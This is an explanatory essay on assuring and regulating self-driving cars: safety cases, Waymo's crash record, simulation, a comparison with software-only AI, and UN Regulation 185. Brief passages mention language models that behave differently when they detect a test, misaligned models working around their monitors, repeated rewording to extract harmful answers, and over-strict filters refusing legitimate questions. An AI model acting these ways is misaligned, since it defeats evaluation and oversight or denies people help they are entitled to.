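Suppose a developer claims that its car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in rain, on mapped city streets at up to 50 km/h. Part of the case might look like this (the limits are invented):

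| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Safety performance indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a dark-clothed pedestrian in plain view at least 40 m ahead | Track tests in artificial rain, recordings of real rain | Artificial drops affect the sensors as real ones do | Share of such pedestrians first detected closer than 40 m (limit: 1 in 10,000) |
| The car stops within 31 m | Brake tests on wet asphalt | Tyres and road allow braking at 4 m/s² | Share of hard stops with weaker braking (limit: 1 in 1,000) |
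| The car slows down when its detection range shrinks | Tests with water and dirt on the sensors | The car can measure its own range | Time spent driving too fast for the range (limit: 1 minute in 1,000 hours) |

The first two claims leave a margin of 9 metres. A reviewer should look for ways the car could still hit a pedestrian even if every claim in the table were true. For example, a child could run out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead. The safety case therefore needs another claim, perhaps that the car slows down beside parked vans.

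A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim or assumption still holds once the car is in service. Suppose the fleet's cars brake at less than 4 m/s² in 12 of their first 4,000 hard stops in rain, three times the limit of 1 in 1,000. If braking falls to 3 m/s², a car needs 39 metres to stop, which uses up almost the whole margin. The developer should lower the car's speed in rain or fit better tyres, even though nobody has been hurt. An indicator like this can reveal a problem after a few thousand stops, long before injuries would.

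Developers can also weaken an indicator unintentionally. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) discusses learned perception that must disengage when a vehicle strays too far from its intended position. It recommends that operators who later permit a larger deviation keep counting violations of the original limit, because otherwise safety could gradually decline without any change in the record.

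Indicators also depend on detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

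UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, requires a safety case for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. As Waymo described it in 2020, the developer must state specific safety goals and argue from evidence that the system meets them. The aim is to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe, not risk-free. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a sensor, a design process or a number of test miles.

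This flexibility lets the standard cover very different designs, but it leaves much of the judgment to the developer, who writes the safety case and has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Even a long case can omit a critical scenario. Cruise's engineers, for example, might have written a thorough case about avoiding pedestrians without considering a pedestrian under the car. The best protection is independent reviewers who look for counterexamples, and Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to challenge a case before relying on it.

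### Waymo's crash record

Some people think crash records have now made most of this argument unnecessary. Waymo (2026) published its latest results on 24 September. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same five metropolitan areas:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
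|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

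Waymo uses the method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. That paper passed peer review, but it used Waymo's data and was published through the company as well as in a journal. Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Better crash protection and braking in newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

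The most important outside check comes from IIHS, whose researchers judged for themselves which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower for Waymo. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60 and 76%. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

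### How fair is the comparison?

Overestimating the human crash rate can make a self-driving car look safer than it is by comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco on these grounds. The study estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, partly because it applied a higher rate to the whole city than the rate it had found with high confidence in a small area.

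Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers in its benchmark to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Injury rates also differ partly because a robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes above a severity threshold and found that people were injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. The first figure rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap.

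If Waymo's injury crashes increased in the same proportion, from 28 to 44%, the reduction would be about 72%. Removing the reporting adjustment as well would still leave a reduction of about 59%. This calculation is rough because Jang's sample covers several companies and earlier years, but it suggests that neither problem could account for the whole result. The reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car.

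Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Of its 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where the reduction was 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Jang found that in severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Jang found no sign that sudden braking by the driverless cars caused any of these collisions, since driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary when struck from behind.

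The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, the smallest reduction of any city except Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher in a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction for that outcome. The studies cover different years and crash severities, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the neighbourhoods where it drives most. The benchmark probably matters a lot, because Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate much higher in San Francisco (6.71 per million miles) than in Phoenix (1.95), while its own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.56).

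### Which outcomes the record can decide

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they drove. Only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse that conclusion. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong for all cities combined, even though it relies on only three crashes, because human drivers would have had about 58.

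The data for individual cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated were needed, and one death would raise that distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

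The comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are safe in freeway construction zones. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as when a car blocks a fire engine. And it can't rule out a rare fault that affects the whole fleet at once, because the cars all run much the same software and the condition that triggers the fault may not have occurred yet.

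Crash records also come too late to inform the decision to start driverless service. By September 2020, Waymo had driven 74,000 driverless miles. At the human crash rate in Waymo's current Phoenix benchmark, human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes in that distance, so a clean record was almost no evidence of safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledged that the statistical noise for severe collisions was extremely large and that other measures were necessary. Waymo needed a safety case to justify its first driverless miles, even if its later record suggests the decision was sound.

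Waymo makes the same distinction today. It uses the crash record to check its earlier safety decisions and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

### New sensors, cities and climates

Waymo combines miles from all its hardware and software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the company's overall effect on safety, but less helpful for judging the sixth-generation sensors. In its 2020 account, Waymo says it judges readiness separately for each vehicle platform, use and ODD.

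Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a good record should count after such a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and assessors had 90% prior confidence in it, as before. The further miles without a death depend on how confident they are that the new version, or the new city, is no more dangerous:

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed |
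|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The 170 million miles is more than the 69 million that a completely new car with 90% prior confidence would need, because in the worst case, 90% confidence in the old car and 80% confidence in the comparison leave only 70% confidence in the new one. If assessors have direct evidence for the new car, they should use it rather than an uncertain comparison. The required mileage rises steeply, from 19 to 170 million, so a claim such as "the new sensors should be at least as good" needs careful testing.

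A change of season gives a similar result. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) gave the example of a car moving from winter to easier summer conditions. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They kept the car unchanged and left software updates to later work.

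Waymo's record is some direct evidence that its safety carries over between cities. Its injury-crash rates in the five areas range only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. This makes a similar result fairly likely in another warm American city. It is much weaker evidence about a snowy one, since none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. The tens of thousands of miles Waymo has driven in snow are useful for finding problems but far too few to measure injuries, since human drivers would have only about 0.4 injury crashes even in 100,000 miles at the overall benchmark rate.

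Cars with new sensors can build up their own safety record fairly quickly for some outcomes. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show at 95% confidence that the new cars are at least as safe as human drivers. At 2 million miles a week, that would take seven weeks, while the equivalent test for deaths would take more than two and a half years. Neither test would cover winter conditions unless the cars drove in them.

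### What simulation adds

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can change a pedestrian's speed, add rain or rerun a recorded drive with new software. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

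Simulation is especially good at exposing a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A company could find and fix many such problems before putting a car on public roads.

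A good result is harder to interpret because it depends on how well the simulator reproduces sensors, tyres and people. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, to decide whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

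Running more simulated miles can't reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. If there is a 5% chance that it omits a dangerous effect of slush on a lens, that chance is still 5% after another billion simulated miles. Engineers can reduce it only by comparing the simulator's results with tests of a real sensor in slush.

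## How this differs from the assurance and regulation of software-only AI

Software-only AI produces text, images or code, or ranks people, without directly controlling a machine. A chatbot, for example, runs in a data centre and exchanges text with its users. It has no camera lens that slush could cover, and if its server loses power, users wait or try again. Developers of these systems use different methods from carmakers, partly because the products fail in different ways.

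The boundary between software-only AI and physical systems isn't sharp. In Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview, Koopman discusses rental scooters whose brakes came on and threw riders. He doesn't remember the cause, but imagines that the payment system flagged the rider as not having paid and applied the brake without checking whether the scooter was moving. Payment software rarely injures anyone, but it can if it controls a brake. Similarly, an AI agent that books meetings would become part of a physical system if someone let it operate a factory's valves.

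### The two practices side by side

| | Self-driving vehicle | Software-only AI |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers assure | The whole vehicle, including sensors, computers and brakes | A model, or a product built on one |
| What counts as harm | Mainly death and injury on the road | Bad advice, discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, help for attackers |
| Specification | Safety goals and written requirements, with training data filling in for perception | Training data and written policies on acceptable output |
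| Limits on the environment | An ODD | Terms of use, filters and access controls |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis, hardware tests, simulation, road tests, crash records | Benchmarks, red-teaming, monitoring of use |
| Independence | Separate hardware channels, independent assessors, government approval in some countries | Separate filters, outside testers whom the developer usually invites |
| After an update | Renew the evidence that the change affects, and sometimes the approval | Repeat the tests that the developer selects |

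A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Several developers of the largest models also publish safety frameworks. In these, they name dangerous abilities in advance, such as substantially helping someone to make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards they will add if tests reveal them. These frameworks start from a model's abilities, whereas a vehicle hazard analysis starts from the harm that could come to a person.

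Benchmark scores have the same statistical limits as test miles. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above 0.3%. If a million similar requests arrived each day, the model could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily.

People who want a harmful answer from a software-only AI keep rewording their request until something works, so real requests won't be similar to those used in testing. Driving hazards such as fog don't adapt to a camera's weaknesses, so a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic predicts future failures better than one measured against a determined opponent, although a car also needs protection from attackers.

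Some products can detect a test and behave better in it than in use, which a mechanical part such as a brake pad cannot do. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and fully control their emissions only then. A large language model can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently in the two without anyone having programmed it to.

Harm from self-driving cars is easier to count than harm from software-only AI. A serious crash has a time, a place and usually a police report, and researchers can compare crash rates with those of human drivers. If a hiring program rejects qualified applicants, most of them never learn why. But self-driving cars can also cause some of the same harms as software-only AI. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport organisation, uses a definition of safety-critical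 systems that includes privacy infringements and financial loss as well as injury. A robotaxi could infringe privacy, for example, by filming every street it drives along.

The largest engineering difference is probably what happens after a failure. Most software-only AI is safe when it is off, so its operator can shut it down and investigate. A driverless car at 105 km/h isn't safe until it has stopped, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep operating after a failure. This requirement comes from the car's speed and mass, and would also apply if people had written all the driving software by hand.

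Updates are usually easier to reverse in software-only AI. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user within hours, though not a model that people have already downloaded. For vehicles, the UN's vehicle forum recommended in June 2024 that updates to AI functions not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a newer version of the UN rules on software updates also requires a software identification number for updates made after a vehicle is registered. An inspector can then find out which software a car is running.

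The two practices look most alike in their management standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and audits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, distinguishes such risk management from a risk assessment, which identifies and evaluates the risks of a particular system. A company could hold a valid certificate for its management system and still have missed the risk that its chatbot might say something harmful to a suicidal user. A carmaker's safety management system has the same limitation, so regulators also ask for a safety case for the vehicle.

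### Guarding a model or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on AI assurance. Under the dependability perspective, engineers must thoroughly understand how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Engineers therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional means. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the learned part itself, for example with better training data, more testing and explanations of its outputs.

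Software-only AI is sometimes much easier to safeguard than a self-driving car. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small conventional program can check every step without anyone having to trust the model. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove, but the checker needs no perception because everything it checks is in the file.

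Medical advice is much harder to guard. A conventional program can compare a dose with a table, but judging whether a reply might lead a particular patient to stop taking her tablets requires an understanding of language. In practice the guard would be another learned model, with errors of its own. A guard for a car in traffic has the same problem, because it has to perceive the road. Whether a system can have a simple guard therefore depends on what information the guard needs, and whether the system is physical only partly determines that.

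Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designs range between the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives, and that both perspectives are necessary wherever the guard needs machine learning. They favour the dependability end. Benchmarks and red-teaming belong mostly to the trustworthiness end, because they test how far people can rely on the model itself. Developers move towards dependability when they limit which files an AI agent can change or require a person to approve each payment.

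However, a car's guard can brake unnecessarily, and a strict filter can likewise make a chatbot refuse a nurse's legitimate question. Better models reduce how often the guard has to act, so making a model more trustworthy is still worthwhile even if the developer doesn't rely on the model for the final guarantee.

### An ODD for general-purpose AI

Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from self-driving cars to assess other AI systems. She argues that most AI assessments audit a system's general properties and ignore the conditions in which people will use it. A general model that handles text and images has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that evaluating its safety becomes intractable. With an ODD, assessors could look for hazards within the stated conditions and for ways the system might leave them.

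Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The operational design domain (ODD) might cover adult patients, English notes of up to ten pages, and summaries that a doctor reads before anyone acts on them. Setting these limits is more useful than asking whether the model is "safe" in general, because an analyst can then ask what happens if a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a tester can measure how often that occurs in such notes. A simple program can also detect notes outside the ODD, such as those in Spanish, and send them to a person.

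An operational design domain (ODD) works less well for a public chatbot. A car can measure its speed and find its position on a map, but a chatbot can't measure why someone wants to know which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A worried parent and a poisoner might type the same sentence, so the chatbot has no way to tell which request falls outside an ODD that excludes harmful purposes. Developers also sell these models for their wide range of uses, and an ODD that allowed every lawful question would do little to narrow the safety analysis.

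Defining operating limits probably suits AI agents better, because a conventional program can restrict which files and websites they use and how much they spend. It also suits companies that build a single-purpose product on a general model, because they know who the users are and the model's original developer often doesn't.

Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, the aim of making AI systems follow human values and goals. In her view, alignment is a kind of system requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm a system can do even when it meets its requirements. Uber's test car, for instance, carried out the one-second braking pause as its designers intended.

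An alignment researcher could fairly reply that a model pursuing the wrong goal is itself a source of hazards, particularly if it works around its monitors, which brake engineers have never had to plan for. But misalignment would then be one cause of harm among several, and developers would still need to look for the others.

### Why the "AI" label still matters

If safety is a property of the whole machine, a regulator might decide to ignore whether the software is AI. A Russian expert once proposed something like this at the UN. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he suggested treating AI as software, and therefore as a design feature that needs no design requirements of its own. He also said that the performance of AI systems is impossible to verify, which seems a better argument for giving AI its own requirements.

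Learned software makes accidents harder to investigate. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on end-to-end driving systems to the UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct how the software had classified the woman at each moment because it had separate stages with recorded outputs. A single end-to-end model may leave no comparable record. Japan also lists benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, and proposes identifying the problems before anyone drafts new requirements.

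Driving tests also rely on an assumption that does not hold for learned software. An examiner who sees a person stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat can safely assume that the person would stop for one in a red coat, but cannot safely assume this of a learned detector. ITF argues that the separate regulatory systems for human drivers and for vehicles are both poorly suited to automated vehicles, whose decision-making differs fundamentally from a person's.

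ITF says that manufacturers may fit their systems too closely to known test scenarios. A model trained on every published scenario could pass them all and still fail on a slightly different street. ITF therefore recommends continually updating and randomising the scenarios. This would be unnecessary for a brake test, because brakes don't learn from test conditions.

There is a strong case for methods specific to machine learning, such as the data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor who treated a machine-learning detector like any other part might ask for its failure rate without asking which streets and weather it was measured in. However, knowing that a component is AI isn't enough to determine how far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian or whether its two computers share a fuse.

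Koopman argues that engineers need several disciplines at once. His book *Embodied AI Safety*, about AI that acts through physical machines, has chapters on safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors, plus a short account of negligence law. Like Leveson, he warns that a system can be unsafe even when its code is correct.

The Tempe crash involved at least three of his four disciplines. The unstable classification was a perception problem, the operator's inattention was a human-factors problem, and the braking pause came from a poor trade-off between hazards. A team of machine-learning specialists could have improved the classifier and left the pause in place. The case for including security comes from other examples, such as the carefully selected bit flips that made openpilot leave its lane.

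Koopman believes, based on decades of work and more than 200 design reviews rather than a survey, that a very large fraction of people working in the field lack one of these areas of knowledge. The remedy is also demanding, because someone still has to resolve conflicts between the disciplines. For example, a security engineer may want to lock a car's controls against intruders, while a safety engineer wants a firefighter to be able to move the car.

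### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. One, UN Regulation 185, is binding in the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to the agreement behind it. The other, a global technical regulation, comes under a different agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, it is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

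Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that the new rules should take effect in roughly a month, but under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to this regulation. It will therefore enter into force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest, and not at all if more than a fifth of the member countries object.

Both sets of rules treat the driving system as part of a vehicle. Regulation 185 covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) calls the approach technology-neutral, so the duties are the same whether engineers wrote the driving software or trained it.

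A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. It must also support its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to Gardner, the system must respond appropriately to failures within its ODD and mitigate risks from "system limitations or failures". That wording covers the hazards addressed by both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

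The draft global regulation requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. It also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical performance limits, such as a minimum detection range, and doesn't prescribe any technology, such as radar or a second computer. A maker of camera-only cars can therefore seek approval, provided its safety case shows that cameras are enough for the stated ODD.

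The rules require one piece of equipment, a data storage system that records safety-related information to help investigators after a crash. It doesn't help the car avoid crashes.

Regulators are discussing whether they could approve a driving system separately from the car. An October 2026 paper by the UK and its vehicle approval agency, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, compares separate approval with existing approvals for parts such as lamps and tyres. A company that supplies the same driving system to five carmakers could avoid repeating some assessments. The drawbacks the paper lists are that requirements are hard to divide, suppliers might withhold information, and legal responsibility is unclear.

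The main weakness of the comparison with lamps is that a lamp's brightness hardly depends on the car around it, while a driving system's stopping distance depends on the car's brakes and tyres, and its view of the road depends on where the sensors sit. The UK paper allows for this by proposing validation in vehicles. Separate approval could then cover the supplier's management and some of its software evidence, while the safety claim would be made for the finished car.

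### Europe, China and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system that serves as a safety component in a type-approved vehicle can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The same requirements apply directly to the maker of a program that ranks job applicants.

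This arrangement avoids two overlapping approvals for one car, but the Commission has to adapt requirements that lawmakers wrote for many kinds of AI. The requirements on training data, record-keeping and robustness transfer fairly easily. Human oversight is harder to apply, because nobody in a driverless car can intervene in the second before a crash. For a robotaxi, it might mean remote staff who can stop the service during a flood but can't react fast enough to prevent a collision with a pedestrian.

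China has chosen more detailed national rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. By law, these standards must be specific and objective, which works well for brakes and lamps because engineers can measure them. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of the standards apply to unusual designs such as automated vehicles. But Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, so a company can certify a driverless car's equipment without passing any federal test of how the car drives.

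NHTSA has considerable power after sale. It can investigate defects, as it has with Tesla, and the Cruise and Waymo recalls show that it treats unsafe driving software as a vehicle defect. It is also examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab. It is updating its voluntary guidance for the period before sale, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and maintenance. Public comments are open until 31 July 2027. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

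### The objection to judging a maker's own argument

Critics can object that under the UN rules a company largely decides how its own system is tested. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group acknowledged that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for manufacturers to explain how they determine what that means. The guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better than the others, which leaves manufacturers room to choose their own.

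Suppose one company assumes a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another assumes 1.5 seconds. With braking at 6 m/s², the first driver stops from 50 km/h in about 27 metres and the second in about 37. A car that needs 30 metres to stop would fail the first company's comparison and pass the second's.

Regulation 185 also has gaps. A British paper from October 2026 found requirements with no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority might therefore have no agreed way to check a claim in a safety case. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) described them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

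However, fixed tests check only the situations they contain. A safety case can also cover a running child, a wet road and a failed power supply, and it commits the company to claims that others can later compare with what happens. Trail of Bits likewise argues that, for AI in general, developers can be held accountable only for claims they have already specified unless there are legal standards. Authorities can also demand demonstrations, audits and further tests under the draft global regulation.

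The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on its reviewers' expertise. ITF notes that this expertise is concentrated in private companies and that public authorities will find it hard to catch up. A regulator without specialists in perception, braking and electronics could approve a long, well-written safety case that omits a critical hazard.

Using both approaches seems better than choosing one. The European Commission already combines a review of the manufacturer's safety documentation with numerical requirements, such as avoiding a visible pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. A few tests like this would set a minimum standard that manufacturers could not argue down, and the safety case would have to cover everything else. Randomising the details would make the tests harder to train for.

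The Commission has also suggested more measurable duties for the next version of the UN rules, including objective criteria for the incidents that companies must report and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut. The Commission also wants indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt. In tests on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, ranking by distance to the vehicle ahead rated a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for ranking by time to collision.

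These data come from human drivers, who often crash after following too closely. A robotaxi that always keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead could score well on both indicators and still drive into a closed lane.
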